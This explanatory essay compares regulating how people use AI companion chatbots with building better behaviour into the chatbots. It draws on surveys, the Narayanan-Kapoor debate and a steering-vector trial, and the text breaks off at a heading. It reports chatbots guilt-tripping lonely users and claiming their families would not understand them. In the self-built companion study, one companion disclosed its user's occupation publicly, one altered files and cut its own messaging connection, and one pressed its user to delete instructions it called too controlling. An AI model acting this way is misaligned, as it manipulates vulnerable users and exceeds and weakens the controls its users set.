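# Governing how people use AI versus building good behaviour into AI systems

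## Two places to act: the person's use and the system's behaviour

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support over many conversations. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Nomi. These offer a character that expresses affection, keeps a steady personality and remembers personal details, and in some cases the user can have a romantic or sexual relationship with it. Many other people talk to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT about their worries or a break-up. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of how to detect unhealthy attachment to chatbots, reserves the term "AI companion" for systems designed for sustained social and emotional interaction. A definition based on use also includes general-purpose chatbots, where most of the companionship happens.

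Talking to a chatbot for comfort is not in itself a sign of trouble. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) argues that the stereotype of the socially deficient user has little evidence behind it, and that companion chatbots often add to human relationships without replacing them. The concern is for people who come to need the chatbot even though it does them no good, or whose delusions or suicidal thoughts it reinforces. Several deaths, and the lawsuits that followed, pushed governments and companies to act from 2025 on. They could govern how people use the chatbot, for instance by keeping children out or limiting hours, or change how the chatbot behaves.

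With many AI products, the harm comes from what people do with the output, such as sending a scam email that a chatbot wrote. A companion chatbot can also harm its user through how it behaves towards them, so companions are a good case for comparing the two approaches.

### How many people use AI as a companion

Surveys put the share anywhere from 4% to 72%, depending mostly on whom the pollsters asked and what they counted.

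American adults are at the low end. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 of them in February 2026. About half (49%) use chatbots, and one in ten use them for emotional support or advice. Only 4% use them for companionship, according to a Pew chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Use varies widely by age. Among adults under 30, 20% use chatbots for support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

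The British figure is higher. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial began and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The question was broader than Pew's, and the respondents had already agreed to talk to an AI for a month, so the sample may lean towards people who are comfortable doing so.

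For teenagers the estimates are further apart. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% had used one for emotional support or advice. Earlier that year, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, reported that 72% of teenagers had ever used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Both sets of figures could be roughly right, because the surveys asked different questions. Pew asked about particular purposes. Common Sense Media asked about "AI companions", gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and told respondents that ChatGPT or Claude could also count if they used it as a companion. A teenager who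 had tried a Character.AI character for fun could be in the 72% but not the 12%.

More recent surveys fall in between. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% used AI as a companion, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 37% of the American children aged 9 to 17 who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Both surveys found more loneliness among the young people who used AI in these ways. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students and found a similar link between turning to AI in distress and poor mental health, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*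 (2026). None of the three surveys shows whether these problems came before or after the AI use. This matters for policy because taking the chatbot away would do nothing about loneliness that was already there.

The evidence suggests that AI companionship happens mostly on general-purpose systems. Kirk and colleagues give figures of 5% for AI designed for companionship and 68% for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, while 10% or fewer use Character.AI. A rule limited to products sold as companions would probably miss most of the people it was meant to cover.

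### Where a chatbot's conduct comes from

When a chatbot tells someone it missed them, it does so because of choices made at several stages, and somebody can intervene at each stage.

A language model is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, from which it picks up how friends, lovers and counsellors write to one another. Raters then compare or score the model's replies, and the developer adjusts it so that replies of the kind they liked become more likely. Kirk and colleagues see a weakness in this second stage, which typically rewards approval in brief, isolated exchanges even though people use the product for months. A warm, flattering answer can get a high rating and still be bad to hear every night. Flattery or agreement at the expense of the truth, or of the user's interests, is called sycophancy.

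The provider, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, then adds standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation and the user normally does not see. They might tell the model to be a concise assistant or to play a devoted girlfriend. Fraser and colleagues describe Replika, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI as built by retraining a language model and writing instructions that give it a coherent character. Many products also have a memory, which stores facts about the user and feeds them into later conversations. Finally, separate programs called filters read the user's message or the draft reply and can block or replace it.

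A provider can rewrite its instructions much faster than it can retrain a model. A provider that bought its model from another company can adjust the later stages but had no say in the first ones.

### What a measure changes, and who has to act

A use-side measure changes who uses a system, when, for how long or with what information, but not how the system behaves in conversation. A system-side measure changes what the system says or does to the same person in the same conversation. The test is whether the measure would change the system's next reply if the person and the conversation stayed the same.

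By this test, an age limit is use-side, because anyone who gets past it receives the same reply they would have received without it. A filter is system-side, because it changes the reply the person sees. It doesn't change the underlying model, but "system" here means everything that shapes the reply.

Who has to act is a separate question from whether a measure targets the person's use or the system's behaviour. People often confuse the two, assuming that rules on use burden users and rules on design burden companies. In practice, most companion laws bind the provider even when they govern use. New York's 2025 law, for example, requires the provider to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that they are talking to a chatbot and not a human being. The notice concerns the person's use, but the duty falls entirely on the company. Users can also act on the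 system's behaviour, for example by writing "don't flatter me" in the settings, without any action by a company or legislature.

Parties other than the user and the provider might also have to act. Parents can set limits. Australia's online safety code, which the industry drafted and a public regulator enforces, also applies to platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These platforms must enforce terms that require their customers to comply with the code. *Regulating AI Companions*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises work on AI agents by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who would divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users according to their ability to prevent and remedy harm. On that principle, a distressed child would probably bear little responsibility.

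### One conversation at 2 a.m.

Suppose a lonely 16-year-old has been talking to a chatbot for more than two hours. At 2 a.m., the teenager writes that it is late and they should sleep. The chatbot answers that it will be sad without them.

An age check may not stop this 16-year-old, because the most popular chatbots set their minimum age at 13. A working check with a limit of 18 would prevent the conversation on this service, though it might still happen on another. Many children below the official minimum use chatbots anyway. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of American 9-year-olds have used one. Age assurance (any method of checking or estimating a user's age, from identity documents to facial estimation) might work better than a stated minimum alone. Some providers use the result to adjust the system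 instead of blocking the user. OpenAI has announced that it will predict users' ages and have ChatGPT behave differently towards those under 18. Here the check triggers a system-side measure, since the same 16-year-old gets a different reply.

If the break reminder appears every three hours, it comes late, after the user has already been chatting for three hours. It may then prompt some teenagers to put the phone down, but the chatbot's next message will be as clingy as the last. This applies to a notice that the app displays. If the provider instead trains the chatbot to mention the time and wish the user good night, the reminder is part of the reply, and therefore part of the system's behaviour.

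A parental control could have closed the app at eleven, or could alert a parent now, but neither would change what the chatbot writes. Both also depend on the parent knowing that the child uses a chatbot, and many don't. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, but only about half of parents thought their own child did.

Only a change to the model's behaviour can change the clinging message that is keeping the teenager awake. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that participants described companion chatbots saying they needed the user, making their love conditional on the user's investment, or claiming that the user's family and friends would not understand. A provider can train or instruct a model not to write such things, and to answer "I should sleep" with a plain good night. This does not depend on the parent or on a correct guess about the user's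 age, and it would also help an adult in the same state. However, it does not address the three hours, and the teenager may still talk to no one but the chatbot that night.

Finally, this conversation probably would not trigger the crisis protocol. The first New York and California laws require the provider to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. One message about being lonely at 2 a.m. does not give software enough to recognise an emergency, and Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI concedes reliable detection is the bottleneck even for acute distress. When the protocol is triggered, it is a system-side measure, because the user gets a referral instead of an ordinary reply.

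Memory is harder to classify. If the provider ships the chatbot with memory switched off by default, that is a system-side measure by the test, because a chatbot that would have asked how Tuesday's exam went no longer does. But the default makes no difference in a first conversation, and the model is as likely to cling to the user as before. It is probably best to call the default a system-side measure that the user can undo by turning memory back on.

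Switching memory off also has a drawback. *From Reliance to Overreliance* points out that a single supportive response may be quite appropriate. It is decent to tell someone "I'm here whenever you need me" once, but it may be bad to say it sixty nights in a row, and a system with no record of the earlier nights cannot detect the repetition. To notice dependence, a provider would need the same memory that makes a companion feel intimate, unless it kept that record somewhere else.

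### Locks and blocks, relational measures and accountability

Fraser and colleagues compared the Australian code, the 2025 New York and California laws, and OpenAI's own safety policies, and sorted the rules differently, into three kinds of intervention. "Locks and blocks" limit exposure to harmful material by keeping a person out (a lock) or stopping the output (a block). Relational measures deal with an unhealthy relationship between user and chatbot, which may develop over weeks without any single message that a moderator would remove. Accountability measures make the provider answer to someone outside the company.

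Set against the division between use and system, their examples fall like this:

| Category | Use-side | System-side |
|---|---|---|
| Locks and blocks | Age checks that keep minors out | Safeguards against suicide content, or against sexual content for minors |
| Relational measures | Reminders that the chatbot is not human; alerts to parents | Moving a distressed user to a less emotive model |
| Accountability | No direct change | No direct change |

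Each of the first two rows includes both use and system measures because Fraser and colleagues group measures by the danger they address, whereas the use/system test sorts them by how they work. The reminder shows why it helps to sort measures both ways. It belongs with the relational measures because it is meant to loosen an attachment, but it doesn't change the system behaviour that fosters the attachment. Fraser and colleagues expect little from it, since people can know they are talking to a machine and still respond to it with strong feeling, but they think it worth having because it is cheap.

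Accountability is a separate question of who must act. A complaints procedure, an annual report to a regulator or a right to sue gives the provider a reason to change the person's hours of use or the system's replies, but doesn't change either directly. The three regimes differ most on accountability. OpenAI had the most developed relational measures but almost no outside accountability. Australia had strong accountability, with penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars, but few explicit relational measures. New York and California relied mainly on lawsuits by people who had already been harmed. Fraser and colleagues conclude that good regulation needs all three kinds of measure. Their evidence comes from a close reading of laws and company policies and doesn't measure harm, so it supports a claim about gaps in coverage better than one about what would work.

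The Australian code also lets some providers choose between changing the system and restricting who uses it. If a provider's system poses a medium risk of producing restricted material, the provider may either reduce the risk of harmful output or put the service behind an age check. The 16-year-old would get a chatbot that answers differently under the first option, but would have no access to it under the second.

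## The proposal to regulate uses of AI and leave models alone

The Australian code sometimes leaves this choice to the provider. Many people who write about AI policy would instead have the law govern what people and companies do with AI in general, and leave the models alone. The best-known argument for this is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. It discusses scammers, terrorists and propagandists, not companions. But if the model is the wrong place to look for safety, training a companion to behave well could be wasted effort.

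In this debate, "model" means something narrower than "system" did in the previous section. It covers only the trained network, without the provider's standing instructions, the memory or the filters. "Use" is broader here and includes the products that companies build on a model. A law forbidding companion apps to beg users to stay would therefore regulate a use of AI, and it would also be a system-side measure. So someone could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's whole argument and still want strict rules on how companions behave.

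### Why safety might not be a property of the model

The essay's main example is phishing, which means sending emails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. But the text of these emails is ordinary, for example a request to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. The harmful content is in the attachment or on the linked web page, and the model that writes the email has access to neither. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

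They find the same problem in other cases. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, so the only sure way to stop a model from helping would be to have it refuse every question about bioengineering. True but misleading posts can do more damage than false ones (50 times more, in research they cite on vaccine hesitancy), so a model that wrote only accurate news summaries could still supply a propagandist with material.

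A phishing email breaks no rule, so even a model that always followed its rules would write one. A model that tries to guess the purpose of each request will let some harmful ones through and refuse many innocent ones. This complaint is different from the familiar one that people can trick models into breaking their rules, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix.

Others have made the point by comparing AI with older tools. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compares model developers to the makers of web browsers, calculators and word processors, who can't ensure that nobody uses their products to do harm. He would regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the investment firm a16z, gives the example of hammers, where the law punishes a person who hits someone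 with one but has no separate rules for how to make them.

The rest of the case is that rules on uses are easier to enforce. A model is a set of files, which people can copy at almost no cost. Once the developer has published them, a rule about how to build models has no effect on the copies already in circulation. A company that runs an AI product is easier to find. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for American lawmakers, that ordinary legal enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction. Where there is one, they think rules on applications and users can be highly effective because these rules act where the harm occurs. A hospital or bank that uses AI also already has a regulator.

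Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should sit outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites already stop a lot of phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Companies that host models can watch for accounts that break the rules. Independent testers can try to build real attacks to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

They still see some use in training models to refuse. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and a model should refuse to produce those. They say the argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to other failures. They exclude the problem of people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice, where they think it makes sense to study the model. That is probably the closest their essay comes to the problem with companions.

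Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception, but a reader changed their minds. The reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor added that many developers do this, and that the tradeoff is worthwhile, unlike refusing to write emails. So a developer may have good reason to restrict a model that lacks the context to identify harmful requests, provided the refusals don't inconvenience other users much.

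### Objections to leaving models alone

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the place where someone deploys it. Deciding which takes skill, and Cullen thinks blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. But they presume that the defence belongs outside the model unless there is a special reason, while Cullen would look at each risk without that presumption.

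Another objection is that calling a model "safe" means little until someone specifies its use. Curl and Rozenshtein compare a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on its application. But an engineer can test a motor after learning what load it must drive, at what temperature and for how long, whereas language models usually come with no such specification. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can certify a model as safe in the abstract. It also suggests specifying a model's use and testing the model for that use.

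That is feasible for products sold as companions. Replika has a stated purpose, so a regulator could require, for example, that users can end a conversation without the chatbot pleading with them to stay. It is harder for general-purpose chatbots, because companionship is only one of their many uses. A provider could declare that its chatbot isn't meant as a companion, but people would still use it as one. The standard would probably have to cover uses the provider can foresee, whether or not it advertises them.

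Regulating AI use by use is also difficult because there are so many uses. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, said that ChatGPT has countless applications and compared regulating them one at a time to whac-a-mole. The witness was speaking only of the more extreme risks. Dean Ball, an American policy writer who is generally wary of regulation, draws attention in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* to another author's thesis that regulating only use may sound friendlier to business but often ends up covering far more. Laws on use could apply to every school and employer that adopts AI, whereas a law on frontier models applies to a handful of developers.

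In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan later proposed regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. The proposal focuses on the most advanced AI. For AI companions, it would cover OpenAI but could miss a small firm that builds a devoted AI girlfriend on another company's model.

A Tennessee bill shows how badly a rule on models can go wrong. The version introduced in December 2025 would have made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to act as a companion or to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations with a user", according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that this would criminalise mainstream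 features of virtually every major chatbot. According to FastDemocracy, the version that became law in May 2026 only orders a study of AI, due by the end of January 2027.

The original bill illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's warning. Most comfort, like most email, is harmless, and a developer can't remove the harmful part without removing the rest. But lawmakers could have forbidden something much narrower, such as a chatbot telling users that it will suffer if they leave.

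### When the chatbot's own behaviour does the harm

Unlike the phishing case, harm from a companion app usually involves no attacker. The teenager who can't get to sleep at 2 a.m. is using the product as the company intended, and it harms them anyway. Punishing misuse would achieve nothing, because nobody has misused the product. The comparison with a hammer also fails, because a hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, while some companion apps send messages to people who have stopped writing.

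Curl and Rozenshtein use a principle from tort law that places responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For deliberate misuse, this may well be the user. For design flaws and foreseeable failures in an application, they point to the company that deploys it. Most clinging messages from chatbots belong in the second group, because the company can change an instruction once for millions of people, whereas each lonely user would have to resist the message every night. One exception is when an adult asks for a jealous character in a story and gets one, since the chatbot is then closer to a general tool doing what its user wants.

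The claim about missing context also seems to apply less well to the 2 a.m. conversation. A model that writes a phishing email has no access to the harmful attachment, but here the harmful thing is the reply itself. The provider's computers also hold much of the context that makes it harmful: the hour, the length of the session, and the user's remark about needing sleep. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a whole account is much easier to judge than a single request, because hundreds of requests provide more evidence. They are describing a company looking for scammers after the event, but the same records could show that someone has talked to the chatbot until dawn every night for a month.

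Curl and Rozenshtein note that psychological harm is difficult to regulate partly because the platforms suspected of causing it often have exclusive control of the behavioural data needed to assess it. A regulator who leaves the provider's system alone and tries to deal with the problem through the user therefore gives up the best source of information.

Even so, the provider doesn't know everything about the user that can matter a lot to whether an answer is safe. For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked three leading chatbots of the time for health and financial advice. They had another AI model score the safety of each answer twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once based on only the question and answer, and once with a profile of the person asking, written by health or finance professionals. Answers that scored 5, or "safe", without the profile fell to 3, "somewhat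 unsafe", when the profile described a highly vulnerable person. For people with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed the same or rose.

The researchers then tested whether users would close the gap by explaining their situation. They added one, three or five facts to each question, choosing either the facts that users said they were most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The exact scores may be somewhat unreliable, because an AI model assigned them and the researchers did not validate them against a large set of human ratings. Each question was also a single request for advice, whereas someone who talks to an AI companion for months will reveal more than five facts, though perhaps not the most important ones.

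So context still matters for some of what companion chatbots say, but not all of it. "I'm here whenever you need me" may comfort one person and deepen another's isolation. It is much harder to think of a user who benefits from being told their family wouldn't understand them. Kempermann and colleagues draw a similar line, counting manipulation and sycophancy among the risks that apply to all users, and advice among those that depend on the person. A developer can act against manipulation and sycophancy without knowing who the user is. As with intimate images, what matters is how much other users would lose, and few people would lose much if a chatbot stopped making them feel guilty for going to bed.

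The timing of the response is another difference. Suspending a scammer's account after the first complaints may still protect most of the intended victims. If someone has killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to, any response is too late for that person. Curl and Rozenshtein say that prevention is more valuable when a harm is hard or impossible to reverse, although it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and risks being too broad.

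For most companions, it also matters little that models are easy to copy. ChatGPT runs on its provider's computers, so when the provider changes it, every user gets the changed version. If anything, the law's ability to reach identifiable companies is a reason for system-side rules, because those companies write the instructions, design the memory and choose the filters. California and New York already have such rules for emergencies. Their 2025 laws require providers to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

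Such rules have their own problems. Curl and Rozenshtein note that heavy use is hard to tell from clinical addiction, that many things besides a chatbot affect a person's mental health, and that American rules on content or design raise free speech concerns. A use-side rule that depended on identifying addicted users would face the same problems. A narrow rule against guilt-tripping might avoid the need to diagnose addiction, but it would still raise free speech concerns.

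### Regulating the interface

A middle position is to regulate what the user can see and control. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One precedent it cites is the one-click unsubscribe button that some countries require in marketing emails. To comply, senders must also build a system that can take people off the list. Similarly, a law that requires an AI's memory to be editable forces the provider to store it in a form that the user can change.

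The researchers examined 22 publicly available agent systems and sorted their interface features into six patterns that a regulator could require:

- The agent shows its reasoning, plans and actions.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over from it.
- The agent needs the user to watch while it handles sensitive material, and collects less information meanwhile.
- The user can set rules, for example about which actions need approval.
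- The user can inspect and edit the agent's memory.
- The interface shows that the agent is working in a sealed-off environment, and whether the seal is holding.

The researchers acknowledge that the displayed reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer, that people told to watch may get bored, and that an agent may nudge its user towards approving. A company can also hide the memory settings deep in a menu, so they suggest that regulators limit how many clicks it takes to reach them. The researchers would start with features that companies have little commercial reason to offer, and have outside evaluators check that the features work.

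Editable memory and user-set rules are the two patterns most relevant to companions. A user could delete a record of a painful break-up that the chatbot keeps bringing up, or write a rule that it must never say it misses them. Either would change how the chatbot answers, so the user would be making a system-side change through a control that the law required the provider to supply. A button to interrupt the chatbot adds less, because anyone can already close the app, including the teenager who finds it hard to do so at 2 a.m.

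Interface rules depend on the user wanting to change something. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot's affection may be the least likely to reduce it, and a child may not understand what the setting does. Feng, Kim and colleagues studied agents that do tasks for people, and users of those agents generally want to catch mistakes. Users of a companion may not see its clinging as a mistake. Interface rules therefore seem useful for adults who have noticed a problem, but a poor substitute for decent default behaviour.

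### Companions that people build themselves

The case for regulating providers assumes that a provider exists, but some people build their own AI companion. They take a general-purpose model, write its character, keep its memories in their own files and set a timer so that it can message them first. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) studies how people set up such companions and what it is like to have one.

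The researchers first read the code, instructions and default settings of twelve open-source projects. Four were companions, and four were assistants for tasks and reminders, which use many of the same mechanisms as companions. One was both, and three were components that people add to other systems. The researchers did not run the software, so their findings concern how the projects are set up, not how they behave in practice.

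They then interviewed ten people who had built or modified a companion. All were women aged 19 to 37, recruited through one social media platform. Nine described the AI as a romantic partner. Six had no programming experience when they started. They used models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and nine of the ten had a companion that could message them unprompted.

In these systems, several parties share the decisions that a provider would normally make. The company behind the model trains its general behaviour. The developers of an open-source project write the default instructions and decide what can wake the model. The user then changes whatever she likes, and the model's output determines the rest. One participant's companion woke on a timer and looked up a school that she had once regretted not attending. She knew that she had programmed the waking, but felt that he had chosen what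 to do once awake. Other participants also understood the mechanism but still experienced the companion as someone with a will of his own.

That creates a problem for accountability, because people may think the companion made a choice that really came from a developer's default. It also creates a problem for notices telling users that they are talking to a machine. *A Life of Its Own* points out that California's first companion law relies largely on such notices, and these participants already knew they were talking to a machine.

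Whether a limit works depends on where someone has written it. Program code can block a message whatever the model produces. An instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives, is only advisory: the model will often follow it, but nothing stops the message if it doesn't. The projects handled unwanted messages in very different ways:

| Project | Type | What holds back an unwanted message | What the limit depends on |
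|---|---|---|---|
| Miru | Companion | A check on whether the user has recently been active | Program code |
| N.E.K.O | Companion | A pause after the user says goodbye | Program code |
| Sentient | Assistant | Quiet hours | Program code |
| GAIA | Assistant | An instruction to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user | The model following it |
| dylan-heartbeat | Companion add-on | A special marker that the model must write to stay silent; otherwise the message goes out | The model writing it |

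A user who only sees the conversation can't tell these apart. The results of saying no can differ just as much. After a user turns down a game, N.E.K.O waits longer before suggesting it again. Miru writes the user's responses to its earlier messages into its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that would show her the note.

Many of the participants' own controls were also advisory. One discovered that her companion had revealed her occupation in a forum post. She had the post corrected, and the companion generally consulted her afterwards, but she described no technical barrier to prevent a repeat. A plain-language rule is probably the obvious choice for someone who doesn't program. Hard limits tended to come after something had broken. Another participant gave her companion read-only access to files after it had altered some on her computer and cut off its own messaging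 connection. A third deleted many of the instructions she had written because her companion strongly suggested that they were too controlling. The study doesn't show that any of this harmed the participants' wellbeing, and its sample of ten enthusiasts can't be used to estimate how common such arrangements are.

Regulating use would achieve little here. The company that supplies the model could check the account holder's age, but the user can delete a break reminder. Holding her responsible as the deployer would penalise the person the law is trying to protect. Feng, Xiao and Shen would start with the projects that people copy and adapt. These should offer limits that the software enforces, such as confirmation before each action, and should send nothing unless the model's output explicitly calls for it. A law could require this of the developers, though some may be hobbyists in another country.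 Another option is to place duties on platforms such as GitHub, as the Australian code does.

Training still has some effect, since the participants relied on models that companies had already trained. One participant stopped using her companion for a while after its personality seemed to change, and she suspected a change to the underlying model. But half of the participants had set up a character that they could move to another model if a company made its own less affectionate.

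Developers have even less control over open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. People can change the behaviour that the developer built in, and the developer can't recall or correct a copy on someone else's computer. It also can't see the conversations, so it can't do the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor count as a possible advantage of closed models. Good training would still help everyone who uses the model unaltered, but neither training nor a rule on use would stop an adult who is determined to have a companion that begs them to stay. The case for legal intervention is also weaker for the women in the study, who were adults and had largely chosen how their companions worked, than for a 16-year-old on a commercial app.

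## A British trial that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship

Changing how a chatbot behaves is only worthwhile if the behaviour affects the people who talk to it. Kirk and colleagues, whose survey provided the British figures on companionship, tested whether it does at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had about 2,000 adults talk to versions of one AI model for a month. Some versions behaved like a friend and others like a rather formal tool.

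The researchers call this friendly conduct "relationship-seeking behaviour". The AI shows a personality, jokes, simulates emotion and claims to have lived through things. It also discloses more about itself over time and signals that it is invested in the user. The definition doesn't include guilt-tripping users or pleading with them to stay. The trial therefore tested something milder than the message that kept the 16-year-old awake at 2 a.m., and closer to how a friendly chatbot ordinarily behaves.

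### How to turn one behaviour up or down

A provider can use standing instructions to tell a chatbot to be warmer. Kirk and colleagues wanted finer control, so they used a steering vector.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer every time the model runs. This pushes the model's internal activity in a particular direction, and if that direction corresponds to friendliness, the replies become friendlier. If h is the model's own list and v is the vector, the next layer receives h + λv instead of h. The multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. At +1 the researchers add the whole vector, at +0.5 half of it, and at 0 none. Negative values subtract the vector, which makes the model colder and more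 formal.

To find the vector, the researchers had three language models write 5,510 test cases, each with a relationship-seeking answer and a relationship-avoiding one. Training then adjusted the vector, but not the model itself, until adding the vector made the relationship-seeking answers more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated its conversations at different settings. The AI seemed friendlier as λ increased, and its replies stayed about as clear and coherent. Its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests also changed little within the range of λ used in the trial.

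Instructions would have been easier to write, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. The researchers simulated users who, partway through a conversation, asked the AI to act more like a tool. Models instructed to be warm then scored about four points lower on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model's score changed by less than a quarter of a point, although the researchers ran this test at a stronger setting than any in the trial. This stability matters in an experiment because it prevents participants from undoing their own treatment.

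### A month of conversations

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited online to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths of relationship-seeking (λ of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). They also randomised whether people discussed their own emotional and personal concerns or debates about UK policy, and whether the AI had a memory. If it did, another model summarised each conversation and the AI received the summaries in later ones. There were 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. 1,820 people finished the trial, and dropout rates were similar across the groups.

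Another 1,506 people had a single session and were due to answer a follow-up survey about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. Comparisons between warm and cold versions are therefore much stronger evidence than those between one session and many.

Most of the results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones and leave out the unsteered model. A six-point difference, for example, would be between a friendly AI and a deliberately impersonal one. The trial had no group that went without AI.

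### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to seek it out or carry on. The two usually go together, but in severe cases such as drug or gambling dependence, people keep pursuing something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this. They measured liking by asking after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting mainly with a weekly question about separation distress, which asked whether the person felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

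After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. After the twentieth, the lead was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones had risen slightly faster. Separation distress, however, rose by nearly 2 points a week across all groups, and faster with the warm versions. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher for people who had a warm AI.

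| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How likeable the AI was | +7.4 |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
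| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI systems in general seeming conscious | +11.0 |
| Believing that AI systems really are conscious | +4.9 |

Excitement that fades while attachment grows isn't necessarily alarming, since the same happens in good marriages. But the researchers were worried that people also felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the warm AI. People grew sadder to stop talking to the AI even as they felt it understood them less.

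However, a single question about sadness at the end of the week measures only part of attachment. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University, lists separation distress as one of four signs in attachment theory, along with wanting to stay close, turning to the other for comfort, and drawing enough security from the relationship to get on with life. The rise over the month also came largely in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so it may reflect that loss as much as growing dependence. The coming loss doesn't explain the gap between the warm and cold versions, because both groups faced it.

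The researchers also included a test that didn't rely on self-reported feelings. At the end of the study, participants could stop immediately or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. But on average, people with a warm AI were not significantly more likely to do so than people with a cold one. Many said goodbye to the coldest version, perhaps because they were curious how it would respond, and 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards. The behavioural evidence for the effect of warmth is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

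Kirk and colleagues then looked at each person's own trend in liking and wanting:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers treat the 23.4% who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. This figure shows little on its own, because if wanting and liking each rose or fell purely by chance, about a quarter of people would show each of the four combinations. The 23.4% also includes people who spent the month discussing policy with a cold AI. The pattern was more common among people with a warm AI, which is more informative than the overall figure.

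### The strongest effects came from moderate warmth

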